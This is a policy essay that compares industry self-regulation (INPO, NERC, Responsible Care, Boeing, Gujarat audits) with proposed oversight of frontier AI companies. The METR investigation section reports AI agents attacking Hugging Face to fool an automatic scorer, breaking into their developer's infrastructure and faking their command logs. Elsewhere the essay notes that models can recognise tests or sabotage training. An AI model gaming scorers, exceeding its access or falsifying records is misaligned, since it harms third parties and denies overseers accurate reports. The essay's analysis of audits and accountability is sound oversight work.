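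Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing letter about top management, and the company's chief executive and its president soon left. Rees presents the commission as the threat that made INPO effective. The commission could make it very expensive for a company to ignore INPO's criticism.

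The results look impressive. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, but by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator joined at once, leaving no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Operators also had a financial reason to improve, since a plant that rarely breaks down earns more. The system can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO's reviewers nor government inspectors had noticed in time.

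Secrecy helps INPO hear about mistakes, since operators are more candid when their answers won't appear in the press or in court. But it also prevents the public from checking whether the grades are deserved. A campaign group tried to obtain INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them confidential because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. The commission could at least read them. An AI version of INPO would need to let some public body read its reports too, so that six companies weren't grading each other entirely in private.

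AI companies could copy the visits and the yearly meeting fairly cheaply, but they compete for customers, which the utilities didn't do when INPO began. Each utility sold electricity to captive customers in its own area, so an engineer who spent two weeks in another utility's control room gave away nothing of value. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a great deal that could help Anthropic compete.

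### Electricity: the standards that nobody could enforce

A failure on one electricity company's lines can spread to another's within seconds. After a large blackout in the north-east in 1965, electricity companies set up the council that later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote standards for running the grid but could not fine anyone who ignored them.

On 14 August 2003 several of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realise what was happening. Within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. A joint task force of the two governments reported in 2004 that FirstEnergy had violated several of the industry's own standards. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with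 penalties.

In 2005, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for the US electric power industry. Power companies still draft the standards and vote on them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each one or send it back. The first 83 became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. One binding standard requires companies to keep trees away from major power lines, and inspectors can check compliance mostly by measuring the distance between them.

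The arrangement produces rules more slowly when the industry doesn't want them. After a cold spell disabled power stations across Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended preparing power stations for winter, but for years NERC relied mainly on voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to about 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths. A mandatory cold-weather standard took effect only in 2023.

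Thomas points to a weakness in the law that may help explain such delays. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can add to or delete parts of FINRA's rules itself. Thomas would let the supervisor of an AI body set a deadline and write its own rule if the industry missed it. This seems right, and the best argument for it is that the winter rule took twelve years, several times longer than modern chatbots have existed.

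Like the signatories of the Joint Commitment, the electricity industry before 2003 had expertise, agreed standards and a sincere interest in avoiding disaster. Even so, one company's failure to trim the trees near its power lines led to a blackout that year that cut off power to 50 million people.

### Chemicals: a code with no penalties

In December 1984 a poisonous gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. To win back public trust, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Every member had to accept codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies. The companies wrote the codes and reported their own progress. In its early years the programme had no outside auditors, and the association didn't expel companies for poor performance.

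In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program worked. American factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so public figures existed for both members and non-members. King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies with some 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those of plants of similar size in the same line of business.

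Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, as were large companies with well-known names. After joining, they improved no faster than companies outside it and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that the programme gave members a good reputation whatever they did, which attracted companies with something to hide. Such a programme can do more harm than good if it makes the public less watchful.

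The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways, and because better reporting can make a careful company's pollution look worse. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for self-selection and again found that membership raised pollution, by about 16 per cent.

The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents: membership reduced the likelihood of one at a plant by more than two-thirds. An explosion in a company's own factory can kill its workers, ruin its equipment and stop production, whereas most of the harm from its routine pollution falls on other people. It makes sense that members took more seriously the parts of the code that protected them. AI companies probably face the same split between faults that drive away customers and harms that fall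 on other people.

The trade association later began to require independent certification. Its early members had the same obligations as AI companies that publish a safety framework where no law like California's applies. The big difference is that King and Lenox had nine years of comparable figures from government records, and no such figures exist for AI.

### Boeing: employees who worked for the regulator

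In aviation, the government writes the safety rules, and the manufacturer does much of the checking. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 people had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

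Boeing was in a hurry with the 737 MAX because its only major rival, Airbus, was selling a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. It wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training for their pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training was needed. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two MAX aircraft crashed after the sensor gave false readings, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

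The House transportation committee's September 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to react when the flight-control software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure from the company, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

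Boeing had strong long-term reasons to make the 737 MAX safe. The crashes grounded the plane for twenty months in the United States and cost the company more than $20 billion. Those reasons didn't prevent the crashes, which weakens the argument that AI companies will be careful because a disaster would ruin them. The pressure from a launch date and a competitor's orders is certain, while an accident is only possible, and each person involved can believe that the flaw they see won't cause one.

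Congress kept the system but changed the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for the agency, and supervisors who interfere with these employees face penalties. The agency must also assign its own advisers to them and examine certain new safety-critical features itself before delegating the work. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems such as MCAS. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing had left out four bolts. The next month, a group of experts set up under the law reported that Boeing's new structure made interference less likely but that retaliation was still possible.

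The internal teams that AI companies must set up under the Joint Commitment will face the same pressure as Boeing's employees, but without a legal duty to the government or a law against interfering with them. Abolishing delegation might not be wise, since flying had grown steadily safer for decades under similar arrangements before the MAX, and no agency could easily replace 1,500 engineers who knew the aircraft. But delegation works only if the regulator keeps enough experts of its own to know which questions to ask.

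### When do companies follow through?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared factories rather than industries. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, and Short and Toffel treated such a report as a factory's promise to police itself. They examined which factories then improved, using records from 1993 to 2003 on factories covered by the Clean Air Act.

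Factories were more likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves if regulators inspected them and their competitors often, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with a bad record were the least reliable. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on the good intentions of companies that have them, but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

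The two findings about government pressure are consistent. A threatened company makes a promise to end the threat, but it has more reason to keep that promise when frequent inspections mean someone will notice whether it does. This qualifies the case for the enforcement pyramid, which relies on threats, though mostly unspoken ones. For AI, it suggests that regular inspections would do more for the Joint Commitment than public threats. The finding that inspecting competitors matters also fits an assurance game, where each company copies its rival.

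### Which conditions does AI meet?

| Industry | Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Can outsiders measure performance? | How strong is the rivalry? | Is there a credible regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities brokers | Only in a crisis | Yes, from prices and trades | Strong, though Nasdaq dealers limited it | Yes, but it acted late |
| Nuclear power | Yes, through public anger and shared insurance | Yes, from shutdowns and output | Weak when INPO began | Yes, it can close a plant |
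| Electricity grid | Yes, within seconds | Yes, from outages | Weak between neighbouring grid operators | Only since 2007 |
| Chemicals | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Yes, from reported emissions | Strong | Yes for the law, but not for the industry's codes |
| Aircraft | Partly, but a rival can gain orders | Yes for familiar parts, poorly for new software | Very strong | Yes on paper, but it relied on Boeing |
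| Frontier AI | Partly | Poorly | Very strong | In the EU, perhaps; not at federal level in the United States |

A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict laws for all AI companies, and Amodei's and Altman's calls for common rules suggest that they know this. So far, though, the consequences have fallen mostly on the company responsible. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI but not Google or Anthropic, and any customer who lost confidence could switch to a competitor the same day, which a utility's customers in 1979 couldn't do. In this respect AI looks more like aircraft or chemicals than nuclear power.

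AI compares worst with other industries on measurement. In those industries, an inspector can count unplanned shutdowns or measure the distance from a branch to a power line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, AI models outgrow the standard tests, the uncertainty in results goes unreported, and a certificate issued on one day may not describe a system that changes the next. Without agreed measures, people would dispute a grade like INPO's, and researchers couldn't repeat King and Lenox's study. The findings would also be more dangerous to hold. According to the same article, no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a body that tests every frontier model before release would become a prime target for foreign spies.

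AI companies compete as fiercely as Boeing and Airbus do, and their product cycles are far shorter. The European Commission's regulatory powers over AI are still untested, and California's maximum fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer.

This record supports Steele's view that self-regulatory organisations could not be enough for AI. None of these industries did well on promises alone, and INPO, the most admired case, depended on an agency that could close a plant. Steele also worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors, and NASD's treatment of the small-order brokers gives him good reason to worry. His opponents can fairly answer that government alone has a mixed record too, since the SEC missed the Nasdaq convention and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed the hole at Davis-Besse.

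Governments can supply some of what is missing. Nuclear companies cared about each other's plants partly because the law made them share the bill for an accident, and Congress could require frontier developers to do the same. If six companies had to split equally any damage beyond the insurance of the company that caused it, Google would have a strong interest in how xAI tests its models. A company could come to rely on its rivals to pay for its risks, so the one at fault would have to pay first and most. Premiums would also have to rise with bad behaviour, which brings back the problem of measuring it. Insurers had decades of data on fires and boiler explosions before they covered a nuclear reactor, but they have very little on AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

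## How could anyone check that an AI company keeps its rules?

Anyone can read a company's safety framework, but only someone with access to the company can tell whether the company follows it. Each signatory of the Joint Commitment must hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, but the signatories have not agreed on what the auditor may see or how independent it must be. An audit is of little use if the auditor can see very little or isn't very independent.

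### What would an auditor have to see?

Until recently, outsiders usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. (Apollo evaluates models for a living and wants the deeper access it recommends, but the Hugging Face attack supports its case.)

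An auditor would therefore need at least six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor can learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether the company ran the tests it promised, and how the model scored | The company repeats a test until the model passes and shows only the last result |
| Internal models | Dangers in models that only staff use | The company supplies a more cautious version than its staff have |
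| Safeguards | Whether monitors catch a determined attempt to get past them | The monitors work but cover only some of the company's systems |
| Incident logs | What went wrong, how often, and how soon anyone noticed | Staff record a serious event as a minor one |
| Staff | Doubts that nobody wrote down | People fear for their jobs |
| Decisions | Who approved a release, and whether they overruled a warning | The real discussion took place in a private chat |

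For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Even with that much access, a reviewer who works this way has to know what to ask for. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised a few days earlier. These evaluators can observe a model during training and follow the decisions about it, so they may notice a problem that nobody thought to mention.

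### Did the company follow the rule, and is the model safe?

Suppose a company promises to ask each model 500 questions about biological weapons and hold back any model that answers more than 100 correctly. An auditor can check that the company tested the right model, asked every question and held back a model that scored 130. If the next model scores 90, the company can release it without breaking the rule. That model could still be dangerous, because the questions may not cover the one step that a would-be attacker can't work out alone.

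There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, and part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose an evaluator makes 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests). If criminals make a million attempts, up to 1,000 could still succeed. Even this estimate assumes that criminals word their requests much as the evaluator did, and that the model didn't realise it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute also finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

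Even without a settled measure of safety, an auditor can check whether a company's evidence supports its claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

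Even the narrower audits in the Joint Commitment, which cover only a company's controls, are loosely defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do them or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then approve its own work. Desai is right about this gap, though her firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter qualifications.

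### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please the company. Factories in western India provide the best evidence on how much this matters and whether anyone can fix it.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plant hires and pays the auditor. The audit team is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send its report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the board could take away an inaccurate auditor's certificate. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them. The board considered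 the reports useless and barely looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment. It included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit of this kind. In each region, half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

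- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated some of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of such a back-check, but not which ones.
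- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed it to be.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, probably because very low ones would have attracted more attention. Under the new system, the rate of false passes fell by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent, and the pollution readings that auditors reported were 50 to 70 per cent higher. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't their customer, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

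Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries. But because they chose at random which plants changed systems, the study avoids the self-selection that made the research on the chemical industry's programme hard to interpret.

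### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s the large American agencies have mostly charged the borrower instead of the investor who relies on the rating. Before 2008 banks bundled risky mortgages into new securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. A US government inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The Council on Foreign Relations paper calls this way of paying for ratings the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

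Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the payments mattered. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted which ratings the agency would later lower. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

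Besides their conflicts of interest, the rating agencies had poor models of the new securities and little experience of what would happen if house prices fell across the whole country. The conflicts and the uncertainty made each other worse, because an analyst who is unsure can favor the customer without lying. An auditor in Gujarat had to invent a number to be lenient, but an auditor of a frontier model could be just as lenient by choosing the more favorable of two defensible interpretations, and would probably feel honest doing it.

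### What carries over to AI?

Central payment would be easy to copy. Six frontier developers could pay into a fund, and a body they didn't control could hire the auditors. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and each developer would soon have dealt with all of them. Rotating the same few people through competing companies would also worry the companies' security staff.

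Back-checks work well when there are many readings to check. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had only about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). An AI auditor may issue only one report a year on each company, and a one-in-five chance of review is a much weaker deterrent. A better design would have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. This would catch an auditor who skipped tests or misreported scores, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about what the scores meant.

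The new audits also reached a regulator that could close a plant, whereas auditors under the Joint Commitment report to the company's own board.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could therefore embarrass an important supplier and lose an important client if it wrote a harsh report.

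Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better, and says it is paying because neither exists yet. But it could give the money to a foundation and let the foundation choose the evaluator, without waiting for rivals or Congress.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a second arrangement, with METR. Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The French technology site Clubic emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), while EconoTimes emphasised that Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive findings. Both are right, and the difference between a veto and a redaction became important three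 weeks later.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

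The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from seeing which methods speed up research. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have agreed with METR's interpretation, so they have to trust its judgement. Competition between developers has made even a good audit harder to check. Anthropic could at least show the full version to a government office such as CAISI, which isn't a competitor.

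*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written before the METR team moved in, argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

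The point about closeness is fair, but METR's record doesn't look like a captive auditor's. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report in May. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and, with Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses in both. METR doesn't seem short of money either, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Six people are still very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Gyges is most persuasive about authority, because Anthropic can take away what it gave voluntarily.

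### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack within weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they had questions about the data or found it incomplete. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models.

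The team received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

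The terms were much narrower than a full investigation. OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team also didn't examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. METR has argued that investigators should be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the fixes deal with the cause, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

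There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Some of the records were also false, because the agents being recorded had worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. METR says the public report notes everything OpenAI removed that was important to METR's conclusions.

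METR also disclosed in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings. But taking away the fee, as the Gujarat researchers did, isn't enough, because an unpaid investigator who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be gentle. Investigators of plane crashes in the United States can legally demand evidence and don't depend on the airline's invitation. For the Hugging Face attack, only a court hearing one of the lawsuits over it might have comparable powers.

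### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, about six weeks after METR's report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

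Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, and how it said it, would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

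Outsiders can't tell who is right. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. Companies need such rules, because otherwise an employee could give a rival's evaluator any information and call it safety work. But whatever the researchers did, an OpenAI employee who has read the news now has a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's question.

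A company could reduce this fear by stating in advance that staff may tell its auditor anything relevant to safety, and by making the auditor responsible for keeping secrets. The law gives only limited help, because California's whistleblower rules don't list private evaluators among the people employees can safely report to.

### Who should set the standards and check the auditors?

The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate three functions, and their funding, from the start: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing infrastructure, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that any evaluator could use, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, but not for the definitions. This puts the industry's money where it does the least harm, because computing power is expensive while a small staff can write a standard.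 The separation wouldn't be perfect. If the tools the companies pay for make some dangers much easier to measure than others, evaluators will tend to measure those.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis also wants an independent standard, but not one written by a federal agency. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so an AI regulator would work for whoever was president. He would copy international accounting instead. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write common standards, and for decades it ran like a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed. Since 2001 its members have worked full-time, given up their ties to firms and drawn their salaries from a foundation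 they don't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

This is a good design for a rule-writing body, and it could use the neutral funding recommended in the Council on Foreign Relations paper. But the accountants took 28 years to become independent, and did so because a government agency withheld something they wanted. They also knew how to count money before they agreed on how to report it, whereas an AI board would have to write standards while researchers were still working out what to measure. Good standards don't make auditors independent, either. In 2000, Enron's auditor worked to detailed accounting standards and earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. AI would need an equivalent of the separate body that Congress created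 after Enron's collapse, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them.

Neither proposal by itself gives auditors a right of access to a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. If the law guaranteed access, an evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about being invited back, which would answer Gyges's strongest objection.

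The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would go further and let private organisations do most of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, so the government wouldn't have to keep up with every technical change. The government could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

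The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator charges $50 million and would delay a model by a month, and that month is worth $2 billion to the company. Even if the regulator waived its fee, the company would still have reason to choose a more lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators, which would probably work for common accidents. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will know within a year.

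Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a private regulator is doing its job. Suppose the government allows each company a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, and a lax regulator lets the risk rise to 1 per cent. Even if that regulator oversaw all six leading companies for ten years, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of no catastrophe (0.99 to the power of 60). The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods as well as their results, so it would still need many of the experts that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

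The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep some of the benefits. The government could assign licensed regulators to companies and pay the regulators more when repeat tests confirmed their findings. Regulators would then compete for the government's approval instead of the companies' business, and companies couldn't choose a more lenient regulator.

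## Would a government punish AI companies it depends on?

Even a government with excellent auditors would have to decide to punish the companies they caught, and the penalty would have to be large enough to hurt. Most of the fines available against frontier developers are too small. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $75,000 a minute. The table shows how long OpenAI would need at that rate to take in enough to cover each fine.

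| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, for a repeat violation | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover | About $400 million | Just under 4 days |

A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would equal eleven days' revenue if revenue were steady. But the EU bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which makes it weakest against the companies that are growing fastest. OpenAI's revenue has almost tripled in a year, so the table assumes that last year's turnover was a third of the current rate of $40 billion a year, which makes the fine about $400 million. If OpenAI had a 30 per cent chance of paying, that fine would deter only a breach worth less than $120 million, about a day's revenue.

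Older laws can produce larger fines, depending on how a court counts violations. In its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But in 2022 a California appeals court counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications separately and upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws.

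### Penalties that would hurt

A government could do far more damage by blocking a release. If customers would have spent an extra $1 billion a month on a new model, a three-month ban would cost its developer $3 billion in revenue, and some of those customers would sign contracts with a rival in the meantime.

A company that loses government contracts can also lose private customers, if those customers supply the government and have to stop using the company's models. A court order may be more intrusive than either loss, because a judge can tell a company how to run its tests and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

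Personal liability affects the people who make the decisions. Florida sued Sam Altman as well as five OpenAI entities on 1 June 2026, seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Companies often insure their executives or cover their legal costs, so the money may matter less to Altman than having to answer questions under oath.

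The trouble with the severe penalties is that the government would bear some of the cost too.

### Reasons to hold back

The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" because it doesn't want to choke off American innovation in the race with China, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. That concern is a better argument against stopping a company's research than against blocking a release. A developer that can't sell its new model can still work on the next one, though with less money.

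The government also uses the same models as everyone else. An agency that relies on a model to find flaws in its own networks will not want the developer shut down. Competition helps, because a government with several suppliers can punish one and keep using the others. Military dependence can also lead a government to threaten a developer for keeping its own safety restrictions. Earlier in 2026 the government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Lawfare calls that attempt "legally dubious".

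Growth gives officials another reason to be cautious about punishing AI companies, and voters may soon have a direct interest in the companies' share prices. *AI governing the AI world* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has pledged to give every American child a share of SpaceX, worth $10.5 billion in total at October prices. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for the public benefit. If these plans go ahead, a penalty that lowers a company's share price will also reduce the value of the shares held by children or the fund.

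The companies also spend heavily to influence the law. The heads of several companies are lobbying for regulation, and Anthropic has promised substantial financial backing for its proposals. That is better than lobbying against any rules, but an official whose law passed because of a company's support may be slow to enforce it against that company.

Altman has floated giving the federal government 5 per cent of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund, which would probably need Congress's approval. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and blocking one of its models reduced that by a tenth, the government's $50 billion stake would lose $5 billion. The government would also have a reason to treat OpenAI better than a rival in which it owned nothing. A government can still enforce rules against a company it partly owns. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and a separate Norwegian agency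 inspects its platforms. But an American president might well control both the fund and the regulator.

### Washington blocks a model

In June 2026 the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic didn't. The Commerce Department then sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, with financial and civil penalties for violations, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). An official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic said it had to cut off access to comply.

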